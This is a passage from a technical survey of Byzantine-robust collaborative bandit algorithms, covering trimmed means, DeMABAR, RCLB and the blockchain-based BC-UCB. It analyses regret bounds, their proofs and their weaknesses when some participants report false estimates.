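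Suppose that f = 1, κ = 1.2, and a participant has pulled the arm with mean reward 0.4 ten times, receiving an average reward of 0.40. The participant has five neighbours, one of them malicious.

| Neighbour | Pulls reported | Average reported | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.60 | Dropped, too few pulls |
| Second | 25 | 0.36 | Dropped, lowest |
| Third | 15 | 0.40 | Kept |
| Fourth (malicious) | 50 | 0.44 | Kept |
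| Fifth | 20 | 0.45 | Dropped, highest |

The new estimate is the average of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.44, or about 0.413. The participant keeps the false report, but it does little harm. If the attacker had reported 0.9, the participant would have dropped that report and kept the 0.45.

### A trimmed average as a mixture of honest ones

Zhu and colleagues make this observation precise in a lemma. They prove that the estimate after trimming always equals a weighted average of honest participants' results, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Xu and Klabjan later use the same lemma for their blockchain bandit.

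The earlier argument for trimming showed that a surviving false report lies between two honest ones. The proof extends this by giving each surviving false report its own pair of honest reports. If b false reports survive, at most f − b were dropped, so at least b of the f reports dropped from each end are honest. Each surviving false report lies between the two reports in its pair, so a weighted average of the two can replace it without changing the result.

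In the example, the false 0.44 lies between the dropped values 0.36 and 0.45, and it equals 1/9 of 0.36 plus 8/9 of 0.45. The estimate of 0.413 is therefore a weighted mean of four honest averages: the participant's own 0.40 and the third neighbour's 0.40, with weight 1/3 each, the 0.36, with weight 1/27, and the 0.45, with weight 8/27.

The estimate therefore cannot be further from the truth than the worst honest average in the mixture. All of these averages come from participants with nearly as many pulls as the listener, or more, so the error disappears as the honest participants learn. The argument fails if more than f neighbours are malicious.

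The participants must also share only averages of their own rewards. In some earlier algorithms, they pass on estimates that already include what others told them. Zhu and colleagues show that trimming does not protect such a scheme. In a group of four, one attacker keeps reporting 1/3 for an arm whose mean reward is 1/2. The honest participants' expected estimate falls to 11/24 after one round and never rises above that, because each round's error becomes part of the next round's reports.

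### Why each participant needs 3f + 1 neighbours

With more precise estimates, a participant can use a smaller UCB bonus. The standard bound for playing alone has a leading term of 8 ln T/Δ for each bad arm. Zhu and colleagues multiply this by a factor g, which equals 1 when the participant ignores everyone. When B neighbours survive the filters,

g = κ/4 + κ/(4(B + 1)) + 1/(B + 1)².

For κ = 1.2, this gives 0.70 with one surviving neighbour, 0.44 with three and 0.34 with nine. It never falls below 0.30, so even a very large neighbourhood reduces the bound by little more than a factor of three.

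Requiring 3f + 1 neighbours ensures that at least one honest participant always has a neighbour whose report survives filtering. For the honest participant that has pulled a given arm least often, all honest neighbours have at least as many pulls, so they pass the first filter. The f malicious neighbours can deliberately fail it by claiming too few pulls, but at least 2f + 1 reports remain. Trimming removes 2f of these, leaving at least one. With only 3f neighbours, the same tactic could leave 2f honest reports, and trimming would remove them all.

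The number resembles the 3m + 1 generals needed for agreement without signatures, but the honest participants here do not have to act alike. They need the extra neighbours only so that a report remains after both filters.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if every participant has 3f + 1 neighbours, the total regret of the honest participants is strictly below the bound for playing alone. For each arm, the proof relies on a gain for only one participant at a time, the one with the fewest pulls, so the guaranteed improvement may be small. A participant with fewer neighbours keeps the bound for playing alone. Both results use the standard bound for UCB as the baseline, not its actual regret, which may be lower.

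The smaller bonus also depends on a weak step in its proof. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent quantities is likely to be from its mean, as if the weights in the mixture were fixed in advance. But an attacker who knows the honest averages can influence those weights through what it reports. The lemma does not depend on this step, but the exact size of g does.

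In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, four arms have values of 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3. The malicious participants report 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so that the second arm looks best. The results are averages over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds each. With five participants, one of them malicious, and an 80 per cent chance of each link, every honest participant had lower regret than it would have alone. The condition requires everyone to have four neighbours, which in a group of five is only possible in a complete network, so it is stricter than necessary in practice.

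The results were less favourable in networks whose links change every round. With ten participants, two of them malicious, the method sometimes did worse than playing alone. The condition requires each participant to have at least seven neighbours, and even if each link is present 80 per cent of the time, all ten meet this requirement in only about 5 rounds out of 100. In theory the group still gains when the condition holds only some of the time. However, the gain in the bound is at most a constant independent of T, and random variation can easily hide it. In another test, participants had 4.5 neighbours on average, and the results differed markedly depending on whether everyone always had at least four.

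Zhu and colleagues also simulate ten advertising firms that choose among twenty advertisements. Some of the malicious firms add random errors to their reports. Others know everything, including the filter, and report the second-lowest value for the best advertisement and the second-highest for the others, so that their reports survive trimming. Regret differed negligibly between the two attacks, as expected from the lemma.

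### DeMABAR: a budget of false rewards or a share of bad neighbours

An honest participant can also report false averages if somebody has tampered with the rewards it observes, for example through click fraud on an advertisement. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, AAAI 2026) proposes an algorithm called DeMABAR for both this problem and malicious participants.

The *corruption budget* C measures the size of a tampering attack. It is the sum, over all participants and rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any arm's reward for that participant in that round. Changing a reward from 1 to 0 counts as a change of 1. The attacker can reach at most a share β of any participant's neighbours, and the participants know neither C nor β. In the Byzantine setting, at most a share α of any honest participant's neighbours are malicious, where α is known and below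 one half. The malicious participants can send anything in every round, as if their budget were unlimited.

DeMABAR runs in *epochs*, each about four times as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, each participant uses its current gap estimates to decide how often to pull each arm, pulling those with smaller gaps more often. It divides the pulls with its neighbours. At the end, neighbours exchange their total rewards and planned pull counts. Each participant drops neighbours with too few pulls, then trims the highest and lowest averages, much as in the method of Zhu and colleagues.

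DeMABAR's participants communicate only between epochs, so they send far fewer messages. With ten participants and 50,000 rounds, the method of Zhu and colleagues takes 500,000 broadcasts, while DeMABAR needs only about 130 because it has at most 13 epochs.

In the Byzantine setting, Hu and colleagues prove that an honest participant's regret is at most of the order of

1/(1 − 2α) · ( sum over bad arms of ln²T/(vΔ) + K ln T/(v′Δ′) ).

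Here v is the size of the smallest neighbourhood among those of the participant and its neighbours, v′ is the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the network, and Δ′ is the smallest gap. Each neighbourhood includes the participant at its centre. The first factor is 1 when nobody is malicious, 5 when α = 0.4, and grows without limit as α approaches one half.

The same bound holds for tampering if β is no greater than α, however large the budget. Trimming then removes the effect of the false rewards, even for a participant whose own rewards the attacker falsifies, because DeMABAR treats that participant's average like any other. If β exceeds α, the bound has an extra term of the order of C/((1 − 2α)v′). With a budget of 1,500, ten fully connected participants and α = 0.2, this term is about 250 for each participant, ignoring constants. The damage stays limited because participants keep testing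 every arm a little and the effect of any false reward halves with each new epoch.

When rewards are tampered with, participants can also use data from neighbours of neighbours. Hu and colleagues restrict everyone to data from direct neighbours when some participants are malicious, because a malicious participant could alter any message it passes on.

DeMABAR's main claimed advance over the work of Zhu and colleagues is that regret falls in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood. But its bound contains ln²T where the older one has ln T. For 50,000 rounds and α = 0.2, DeMABAR's leading term is smaller only when v is above about 18, ignoring constants.

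The saving also may not continue indefinitely. Yin and colleagues proved that part of the error remains however large the group is, and this limit should apply here too, since estimating an average is about the simplest problem of the kind they study. The proof for DeMABAR relies on the same pairing of false and honest reports as the lemma above, but it gives an error that keeps shrinking as the neighbourhood grows, which seems hard to reconcile with that limit for very large neighbourhoods.

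Hu and colleagues test DeMABAR over 50,000 rounds with ten or twenty arms. In one test, the attacker can tamper with all ten participants' rewards but has a total budget of 1,500 to 4,000. The smallest budget could turn 0.3 per cent of all rewards from 1 to 0. In another test, the attacker targets three participants with a budget of 6,000 to 16,000. DeMABAR had the lowest regret in every case, while the method of Zhu and colleagues lost reward at a nearly constant rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which always includes a participant's own average and was not designed for false rewards.

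The Byzantine test is closer to what both methods were designed for. Two participants were malicious, and no honest one had more than one malicious neighbour. The attackers either reported roughly the opposite of the truth with inflated counts or added random errors. DeMABAR again performed better, but a good single-player algorithm did about as well. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network was too small to show the benefit of collaboration, which fits the calculation above.

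### A total, a number of neighbours and a share

The same attackers can be harmless under one of these methods and ruinous under another, because each limits a different quantity.

| | Vial and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker falsifies | The name of the best arm | Averages and pull counts | Total rewards and pull counts |
| How attackers are counted | Total m, or malicious neighbours in a general network | At most f neighbours of any participant | At most a share α of any neighbourhood |
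| When collaboration helps | m is small compared with K | Everyone has at least 3f + 1 neighbours | α is below one half and neighbourhoods are large |
| What honest participants must know | Roughly how many are honest | f | α |

Suppose a participant has ten neighbours, four of them malicious. If the participants exchange recommendations, the four attackers add the equivalent of a few arms to its exploration. This matters little with 100 arms, but with five arms the participant would do about as well playing alone. If they exchange averages under the rules of Zhu and colleagues, tolerating four attackers (f = 4) requires 13 neighbours, so the participant has no guaranteed gain, but its bound is no worse than for playing alone. DeMABAR permits a malicious share of α = 0.4, but the factor 1/(1 − 2α) is then 5, which cancels nearly half of the benefit ten neighbours could provide.

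Adding honest neighbours makes the 3f + 1 requirement easier to meet and lowers the share α, but it does not reduce the number of bad arms that the existing attackers can recommend.

The guarantees in all of these networks hold even if honest participants end up with different estimates and pull different arms. A malicious participant can therefore send 0.40 to one neighbour and 0.50 to another without causing the deadlock that a dishonest commander can cause. The neighbours have no reason to compare the two messages, so they don't discover the lie.

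## False estimates sent to a trusted server: regret as the malicious share grows

When an honest server combines all the reports, a malicious participant can attack only with false estimates. But the server decides which arms everyone pulls, so a false estimate can harm all the honest participants at once. In *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022) work out how much regret false estimates can cause when a share α of the M participants is malicious.

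### Arms described by features

In their *linear bandit*, each arm is a list of d known numbers, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown and the same for everyone. For a smart-home device, the numbers might describe its price, size and battery life. Pulling one arm also gives information about the others, so the difficulty depends much more on d than on the number of arms.

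The bounds for networks without a server contain ln T/Δ, which grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks. Mitra and colleagues instead bound the regret for whichever gap makes it largest. A gap much smaller than 1/√T cannot be detected in T rounds, but pulling the wrong arm in every round then adds less than T × 1/√T = √T to the regret. Large gaps add little regret because the learner soon detects them. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a participant who plays alone can keep its regret to the order of √(dT), and M honest participants who pool their results can each reduce this to √(dT/M).

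### RCLB, phase by phase

The server's algorithm is Robust Collaborative Phased Elimination for Linear Bandits, or RCLB. It begins with all the arms and a target precision ε of one half. Each phase has five steps:

1. The server decides how to divide the pulls among the remaining arms so that it can estimate all of them well. It uses a standard method for designing experiments.
2. It calculates the total number of pulls it needs for precision ε, which is of the order of d/ε², and assigns 1/M of them to each participant.
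3. Each honest participant makes its pulls, estimates the d weights from its own rewards and sends the estimates to the server. Malicious participants send whatever they like.
4. For each remaining arm, the server computes the mean reward that each participant's weights imply, and takes the median of these M numbers.
5. It drops every arm whose median is more than 2γ below the highest one, then halves ε for the next phase.

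The margin γ is a constant times (1 + α√M)ε. Each participant makes only 1/M of the pulls, so its estimate has a random error on the order of √M ε. The median of many honest estimates reduces this error to about ε. Attackers can shift the median by about α times one participant's error, which adds α√M ε. With 100 participants, ten attackers double the margin and forty multiply it by five. If the margin were too small, false reports could eliminate the best arm, and if it were too large, bad arms would stay in play too long. The server therefore needs to know α or an upper limit on it.

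Mitra and colleagues take the median for each arm directly. This avoids an extra factor of √d in the regret, which they find can arise from combining the participants' weights into one robust estimate before ranking the arms.

The regret bound follows from the margin. With high probability, every arm still in play has a gap of at most 8γ. A phase takes each participant about d/(Mε²) rounds, so it costs at most the order of (1 + α√M)d/(Mε). This doubles from one phase to the next, so the last phase dominates the total. Because the last phase must fit into T rounds, 1/ε is at most about √(MT/d). Substituting this gives each honest participant a regret of the order of

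(α + 1/√M) √(dT).

The result requires α < 1/2 and T ≥ Md. The server and participants communicate only once per phase, and the number of phases grows with the logarithm of MT.

### The cost of ten or forty attackers

The term 1/√M is the fraction of the regret that remains when M participants share the work, and the attackers add the term α. The table gives the bound for 100 participants with d = 5 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. On the same scale, the bound for playing alone is 224.

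| Malicious participants | α + 1/√M | Regret bound | Improvement over playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 22 | Tenfold |
| 10 | 0.2 | 45 | Fivefold |
| 40 | 0.5 | 112 | Twofold |

With ten attackers, the two terms are equal. If the group grows to 10,000 participants and a tenth are still malicious, the sum falls only from 0.2 to 0.11. The sum falls much further if all the newcomers are honest. With forty attackers among 1,000 participants, it is 0.04 + 0.03, or about 0.07.

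The gain over playing alone would disappear when α + 1/√M reached 1. For 100 participants, this happens at α = 0.9, well past the point where the median fails. Ignoring constants, any group of four or more keeps some gain if fewer than half its members are malicious.

Once constants are included, the gain from collaboration may disappear at a much smaller malicious share. Mitra and colleagues also adapt their method to a *contextual* bandit, in which the features of each arm change every round. They plot a regret bound of 17(α + 1/√M)√(dT) for collaboration and 3√(dT) for playing alone. With 100 participants, the bound for collaboration is lower only if α is below about 0.08. In their simulation, collaboration still helped at α = 0.1, so the bounds are too loose to locate the break-even point.

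The simulations for the linear bandit use 50 arms and d = 5. The attackers lower good rewards by 5 and raise poor ones by 5 before computing their estimates. When the server takes plain averages, regret grows linearly with T even if only one tenth of the participants are attackers. RCLB keeps regret growing more slowly than T, and with 100 participants and ten attackers it does considerably better than playing alone. Its regret rises as the malicious share α goes from 0.05 to 0.25, the highest tested. In another test, the attackers choose reports that make the average of all the weights exactly the negative of the true weights, which defeats plain averaging but not RCLB.

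### Why the attackers' term cannot be removed

Mitra and colleagues show that some regret of order α√T is unavoidable by constructing two situations that look identical to the server. Suppose there are two arms, with α = 0.1 and T = 10,000. The first arm has the same mean reward in both situations. The second arm's mean reward is 0.0014 lower than the first's in situation A and 0.0014 higher in situation B.

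Some full records of a participant's 10,000 rewards from the second arm are slightly more likely in A and others in B, but the total difference in probability is only one ninth. There is one attacker for every nine honest participants, which is just enough to make up that difference. In A, the attackers send records that are more common in B, and in B they do the reverse, so the mixture of honest and false records is the same in both situations.

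The server must therefore choose the first arm equally often, on average, in situations A and B. Whichever arm it pulls is wrong in one of them, so the two regrets add up to 0.0014 × 10,000 = 14, and at least one is 7 or more. More participants don't help, because their records follow the same mixture in both situations.

The proof differs from the setting of RCLB in two ways. Each participant is malicious with probability α, independently of the others, so the number of attackers varies. With 100 participants and α = 0.4, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least half are malicious. The proof also covers only methods in which everyone pulls the same arm in each round. This restriction probably matters little, because an honest participant's own rewards would hardly help it tell the two situations apart. Even if the participant pulled the second arm in all 10,000 rounds, its average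 reward would have a typical error of 0.01, more than three times the difference between the situations.

The upper and lower bounds match in α and T, up to logarithmic factors. Mitra and colleagues leave open whether the attackers' term must also contain √d, since their two-armed example doesn't cover larger d. The example also needs a gap of order α/√T, and attackers may do much less harm when the gap is larger.

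The lower bound adds to the doubt about DeMABAR's results for very large groups. Hu and colleagues claim an upper bound that is of order ln T · √(T/M) for a fixed α, with two arms at the least favourable gap and everyone connected. This falls below the lower bound's α√T when the group is large enough. The lower bound does not formally apply, because DeMABAR's participants may pull different arms, but their own rewards would hardly help them here.

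Two papers from 2026 obtain bounds of a similar form in reinforcement learning, where an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. In federated Q-learning, participants estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation, and a server combines their estimates. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, divide the participants into groups, average each group's reports and take the median of the averages. For M participants with T samples each and a malicious share α, the error is of the order of 1/√(MT) + √(α/T). The √α term arises because one attacker can spoil a whole group's average. With ten attackers among 100 participants, guaranteeing that most groups are honest takes more than 20 groups. The groups then average fewer than five members each, so their averages are noisy.

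*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) uses a trimmed mean instead, which reduces the attackers' term to α/√T. For ten attackers among 100 participants, this lowers the whole bound from about 0.42/√T to 0.2/√T, ignoring constants. The paper also proves that the α/√T term is unavoidable. However, both papers measure the error of the final estimates rather than the reward lost while learning, so they do not tighten the regret bound for bandits.

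### When honest participants disagree

RCLB's regret grows more slowly than T because the server receives honest evidence in every phase. A single learner has no such source of honest evidence if an attacker can alter its rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives a method with regret of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors, where C is the attacker's total budget and the dC term is unavoidable. If the attacker can alter a fixed share of all rewards, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret.

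Regret can also grow linearly when most participants are honest, if their goals differ. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies participants who jointly adjust a model. In each round, each participant has a loss that depends on the model and proposes a small change that would reduce that loss. The server combines the proposals with a robust rule such as the median. Regret is the honest participants' average loss, summed over the rounds, minus the same sum for the best fixed model. The losses are *adversarial*, meaning they need not follow any common pattern across participants or over time.

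One of their examples has three participants and a model with a single parameter w. The first participant's loss is ½(w − 1)², which is smallest at w = 1, and the second's is ½(w + 1)², which is smallest at w = −1. Both are honest, and their average loss is smallest at w = 0, where it is ½. The model starts at w = 1. The first participant proposes to stay there, the second proposes a move towards −1, and the third, which is malicious, copies the first. The median proposal is therefore 1 in every round. The average honest loss there is 1, which is ½ more than at w = 0, so the regret after T rounds is T/2.

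Dong and colleagues prove that linear regret is unavoidable for gradient descent with a broad class of robust rules, but the example can be extended to any method. Suppose instead that the first and third participants are honest and both prefer 1, while the second is lying. The server receives the same messages as before, but the best model is now 1. The regret in each round is ½w² in the original case and ½(w − 1)² in the new one. Their sum is at least ¼ whatever w the server chooses, so the total regret is at least T/8 in one of the two cases.

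The server cannot determine which participant is lying by collecting more data, because the disagreement between the honest participants never averages out. In the bound that Dong and colleagues prove, the linear term is proportional to σ², where σ bounds the distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average, so the term disappears if the honest participants always agree.

Regret can still grow linearly in T when all honest losses are independent draws from the same distribution, so that honest participants disagree only because of noise. Suppose each honest participant's loss in each round is ½(w − 1)² or ½(w + 1)² with equal probability. Half the time the two honest participants pull w in opposite directions, and the attacker can always side with the one that pulls it towards 1. The median then moves w towards 1 three times out of four, so w averages 0.5 instead of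 0, and the regret is again at least T/8.

Honest participants can counter this by averaging out the noise before they report. Dong and colleagues use *momentum*, where each participant bases its proposal on a running average of its past gradients. This makes honest proposals more alike, so the attacker has less room to shift the median while staying within their range. With suitable settings, regret grows only as √T or ln T. RCLB has a similar effect because participants report averages over longer and longer phases.

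In a test with 30 participants, five of them malicious, regret with momentum grew more slowly than T when everyone's data came from the same distribution. When the data differed between groups of participants, regret grew linearly with T, and momentum sometimes made it worse.

### A threshold and a price

A method's *threshold* is the malicious share at which its guarantee fails. Attackers can still do harm below the threshold, and that harm can grow as their share rises. For example, suppose a server takes the median of 100 reports, the honest reports follow a normal distribution, and all attackers report very high values. Ten attackers shift the median by about 0.14 of an honest report's standard deviation, 40 by nearly 1, and 49 by about 2. Fifty attackers can move it as far as they like.

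The shift therefore grows faster than α as α approaches the threshold. Going from ten to forty attackers quadruples α but multiplies the shift by almost seven. The constants in the bound for RCLB obscure this difference.

The added regret also depends on the aggregation rule. For the trimmed mean, the linear term that Dong and colleagues derive contains the factor α(1 − α)/(1 − 2α)², which is 0.14 for α = 0.1, 6 for α = 0.4 and about 625 for α = 0.49. This steep rise comes at least partly from the proof. When the model is a single number, trimming always keeps the result within the range of honest reports, so the actual error cannot grow like this.

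Some thresholds are specific to a method rather than limits on what any method can tolerate. Dong and colleagues' guarantees require fewer than a third of participants to be malicious for the FABA rule, and no more than a tenth for centred clipping. Mitra and colleagues extend RCLB to rewards that are a nonlinear function of the weighted sum, as the probability of a click might be. Because this version uses a different robust estimator, its guarantee fails at a malicious share of about 28 per cent instead of one half.

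The effect of crossing a threshold depends on how much the participants rely on one another. In a network without a server, a participant with fewer than 3f + 1 neighbours still has the regret bound for playing alone. RCLB has no such guarantee, because its participants pull only the arms that the server assigns, and the server never brings back an arm it has dropped. A malicious majority can make the server drop the best arm in the first phase, and every honest participant then loses at least the smallest gap in every later round.

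## A bandit run on a blockchain: regret with up to one third or one half malicious

Xu and Klabjan's algorithm, BC-UCB, replaces the trusted server with validators from the group. Everyone acts on one shared set of estimates, as under RCLB, but the group must now agree on them in every round before members receive their rewards.

### One round of BC-UCB

The first L rounds are a *burn-in* period, with L of the order of ln T, in which honest participants pull the K arms in rotation. After that, each round has seven steps:

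1. Each honest participant pulls the arm with the highest score, which is the global estimate plus a bonus of (C₁ ln t / n)^β. Here n is the number of times the participant has pulled the arm, and C₁ and β are constants.
2. All participants send the validators their average reward for each arm.
3. Each validator drops participants who have pulled some arm much less often than it has. A participant stays if its count for every arm, multiplied by a constant k, is greater than the validator's own count.
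4. If more than 2f participants remain, where f is the number of malicious participants, the validator drops the f highest and the f lowest averages for each arm. The surviving reports make up its trusted list.
5. A commander signs its trusted list and sends it to the other validators, who run the signed-message protocol SM. Other validators then take their turns as commander. The group accepts a list only if more than half of the validators end up with the list that the honest validators computed.
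6. The validators average the reports on the accepted list and combine the result with the last approved estimate. This gives the new global estimate.
7. An automatic check approves or rejects the *block*, the entry that the group wants to add to the ledger. If the block passes, the participants receive their rewards and the new global estimates. Otherwise nobody receives anything.

Suppose four honest participants again report 0.38, 0.39, 0.41 and 0.42 for the arm worth 0.4, and the fifth reports 0.9. With f = 1, the validators drop 0.38 and 0.9 and average the rest, which gives 0.407. If the last approved estimate was 0.40 and the two are weighted equally, the new global estimate is 0.403.

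The participants keep their pull counts in step 3 secret so that attackers cannot work out who pulled which arm and what reward they got. They do this with *secure multi-party computation*, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result without revealing the inputs. The method doesn't check the counts, so a malicious participant can still claim any number of pulls.

The check in step 7 is weak because it passes any global estimate of 2 or less, although no arm here can be worth more than 1. In practice it catches only failures to reach agreement, when the validators have no accepted list and set the estimate to infinity.

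Agreement takes many messages. In both theorems here, every participant is a validator. For the first, Xu and Klabjan use about M/3 + 1 commanders, so that at least one is honest when no more than a third of the M participants are malicious. Each commander's run of SM takes M + 1 rounds of messages. For each participant in a group of 100 to pull one arm once, the group would need about 34 runs of 101 rounds, or some 3,400 rounds if the runs follow one another.

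### What each attack costs

Suppose the two arms are again worth 0.6 and 0.4. An honest participant who pulls the worse arm loses 0.2 on average. If the group rejects the block, the participant loses the 0.6 expected from the better arm, so one rejected block does as much harm as three wrong pulls. The participant also learns nothing from that round, because it updates its averages and counts only after a block is approved. If an attacker could stop one block in 20, each honest participant would lose 300 in expected reward over 10,000 rounds, and the loss would grow in proportion to T.

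Xu and Klabjan define regret in two ways. In one, the best arm also earns nothing in rejected rounds, so a rejected block adds no regret. The other, which their proofs use, compares the participants' rewards with what the best arm would have earned in all T rounds, so it includes the reward lost in rejected rounds.

A false estimate can reduce the honest participants' rewards in two ways. It can lead them to pull the wrong arm, which loses them Δ each time. Also, if the accepted list contains a report from a malicious participant, the *environment*, Xu and Klabjan's term for whoever gives out the rewards, takes an amount c from each honest participant's reward and adds c to each malicious participant's. They present this as an incentive to take part and a penalty on inaccurate information, though the penalty falls on the honest participants.

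A participant can also stop a block by sending different reports to different validators. In step 2, the fifth participant could send 0.40 to the first and second validators and 0.9 to the third and fourth. The first two would then trust the reports of participants 2, 3 and 5, and the other two would trust those of participants 2, 3 and 4. If the fifth participant abstains from the vote, neither list is supported by more than half of the five validators, so the group rejects the block.

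The fifth participant can repeat this every round, and Xu and Klabjan's proofs do not cover it. The proofs assume that agreement fails only if somebody forges a signature, which takes for granted that all honest validators start with the same reports. The group could fix this by running SM on every report before trimming, but this would require more messages.

### Theorem 1: at least two thirds honest

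Xu and Klabjan prove seven regret bounds. Theorems 1 and 2 assume a limit only on the total number of malicious participants, while the later theorems also depend on the kind of attack each malicious participant makes.

Theorem 1 applies when at least two thirds of the participants are honest and the charge is a constant c between 0 and 1. The exponent β is 1/2, so the bonus has the usual square root. If the group approves every block, the expected total regret of the honest participants is at most

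(c + 1)L + H · Σ ( 4C₁ ln T/Δ + π²Δ/3 ) + HK/l^(T−1).

The sum runs over the worse arms, each with its own gap Δ, and the other symbols are:

- H, the number of honest participants
- L, the length of the burn-in period
- K, the number of arms, and T, the number of rounds
- l, the length of a signature
- C₁, the constant in the bonus, which must be at least 6Hkσ², where k is the constant from step 3 and σ² measures the noise in a single reward and is at least 1/H.

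The first term is the loss during the burn-in, when each honest participant can lose up to 1 + c per round. Strictly, this term should be H times as large, but it would still grow only as ln T. The middle term comes from the standard UCB argument, which here bounds the number of pulls of each bad arm by about 4C₁ ln T/Δ².

The last term covers forged signatures. Xu and Klabjan bound the probability that a forgery ever spoils a block by 1/l^(T−1), which is too low for signatures of a fixed length. A random guess at a 256-bit signature succeeds with probability at least 1 in 2²⁵⁶, and their bound falls below that after 33 rounds. Both probabilities are too small to matter in practice.

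Xu and Klabjan define the constant k as at least the largest pull count for the arm times K/L. The best arm's count grows nearly in proportion to t, so k would too. C₁ would grow with k, making the bound worthless. The proof instead takes k to be between 1 and 2. This is reasonable, because honest participants have equal counts after the burn-in and then use the same global estimates. Apart from ties, they all pull the same arm in every round, so their counts stay equal. A fixed k slightly above 1 would therefore keep every honest participant.

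### Plausible reports and the missing charge

Theorem 1 contains no charge after the burn-in period. According to the proof, this is because a malicious report can then reach the trusted list only when fewer than 2f participants pass the filter on pull counts. The proof cites Zhu and colleagues' lemma about trimmed averages.

The lemma doesn't support this claim. Its proof replaces each *surviving* malicious report with two honest ones, but only as a step in the algebra. The malicious report stays on the list and still affects the average, which is the condition for the charge.

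A malicious participant can do harm even with a plausible report. If the fifth participant reports 0.40 instead of 0.9, the validators drop 0.38 and 0.42 and keep 0.39, 0.40 and 0.41. The estimate is exactly right, but the list includes a malicious participant, so each honest participant loses c. With c = 0.1, if an attacker manages this in every round, each honest participant loses 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, half of what they would lose by always pulling the worse arm.

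The attacker doesn't need to know the other reports to stay on the list. If it pulls the same arms as the others and reports its averages truthfully, its report for an arm is equally likely to have any rank among the five. The middle three survive, so the attacker stays on the list at least 60 per cent of the time.

Xu and Klabjan recognise the difficulty later in the paper, in section 4.6, where they say that if malicious reports are close enough to honest ones, the charge never stops and regret is linear in T. They treat this as a problem only when more than a third of the participants are malicious, but the argument does not depend on how many are malicious, and the same problem arises with one in five. In their discussion of incentives, they conclude that under a constant charge the attackers' best strategy is to send accurate reports and remain unidentified.

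Theorem 1 therefore needs a further assumption, such as the minimum distance between false and honest reports that Xu and Klabjan introduce for a later theorem. Without it, the bound can at most describe the regret from choosing the wrong arm. When malicious participants report accurately, they don't worsen that choice, so the entire linear loss comes from the charge.

The proof also uses the lemma to conclude that the combined estimate equals the arm's true mean on average. Like Zhu and colleagues' own proof, this step leaves out the attackers' influence on the weights. If the fifth participant always matches the highest honest report, the validators average the three highest of the four honest values, so the estimate is biased upward. Zhu and colleagues warn that a trimmed average can remain biased in this way. The bias leaves a gap in the proof, but it doesn't make the estimates useless,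 because it shrinks as the honest averages approach the true mean.

### Theorem 2: more than half honest

Theorem 2 allows up to half of the participants to be malicious and replaces the constant charge with one that shrinks as the estimates improve:

c_t = the smallest value, over all arms, of |global estimate − true mean|⁶.

Malicious participants who report accurate values now do almost no harm to the others. The penalty is small even when the estimates are wrong. It is one millionth per round if every estimate is off by 0.1, and about 0.016 if every estimate is off by 0.5. Because the formula takes the smallest value across the arms, attackers can also avoid the penalty by falsifying every arm's estimate except one.

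Two other parts of the algorithm change. The exponent β falls from 1/2 to 1/6, which makes the bonus shrink much more slowly. In round t, the newest result also gets a weight of only 1/t in the global estimate, instead of one half. If the group approves every block, expected total regret is at most

(c + 1)L + O(ln T) + HK/l^(T−1),

where c is now an upper limit on the charge and O(ln T) stands for a term that grows no faster than a constant times ln T. The proof borrows a result from Dong and colleagues. A robust average stays close to the honest average as long as the honest reports are close to one another, which they are after enough pulls.

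The group corrects errors in its estimates slowly because new results get little weight. If an estimate is off by 0.1 in round 1,000 and every later result is exactly right, the estimate is still off by 0.05 in round 2,000. Under the rule for Theorem 1, the same error would halve in a single round. The proof of Theorem 2 uses a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. This corrects the estimate for a rarely pulled arm much faster than the stated rule does, so the proof doesn't quite cover the algorithm as described.

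The malicious participants must also be strictly fewer than half. If exactly half are malicious, trimming f reports from each end leaves none. Even a narrow honest majority is not enough with the steps as written, because attackers can empty the trusted list by claiming too few pulls. Suppose two of five participants are malicious, so f = 2. If both falsely claim to have pulled nothing, the filter in step 3 removes them and three honest reports remain. Trimming two from each end then leaves nothing, so the group rejects the block and nobody gets paid, which is the same result as a consensus attack.

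When more than two thirds of participants are honest, this tactic fails because more than 2f honest reports always remain. Zhu and colleagues require 3f + 1 neighbours for the same reason. To repair Theorem 2's version, the validators could subtract the number of participants who fail the filter from f before trimming, since honest participants always pass and anyone who fails is therefore malicious.

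### How the gap disappears into O(ln T)

Both theorems give regret of order ln T, but this notation omits the gap, and the two bounds depend on the gap very differently. The shared order therefore doesn't mean that the group can go from one third to one half malicious without a worse regret bound.

The difference comes from the bonus. With C₁ = 1 and 10,000 pulls by round 10,000, the bonus is about 0.03 in Theorem 1 and about 0.31 in Theorem 2. A participant stops pulling a bad arm once the bonus is below half the gap. This takes 4C₁ ln T/Δ² pulls with the square root in Theorem 1 and 64C₁ ln T/Δ⁶ with the sixth root in Theorem 2. (Xu and Klabjan give 4C₁ ln T/Δ⁶ for Theorem 2, but halving a sixth root takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many pulls.) Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so regret grows as 1/Δ in Theorem 1 and as 1/Δ⁵ in Theorem 2.

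The last column gives the number of rounds after which Theorem 2, with C₁ = 1 and two arms, guarantees less regret than always pulling the worse arm.

| Gap Δ | 1/Δ (Theorem 1) | 1/Δ⁵ (Theorem 2) | Rounds before Theorem 2 guarantees anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 32 | 44,000 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3,125 | 17 million |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100,000 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.2 million | 100 billion |

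At a gap of 0.1, a group that ran one round per second would need more than 40 years to reach that point.

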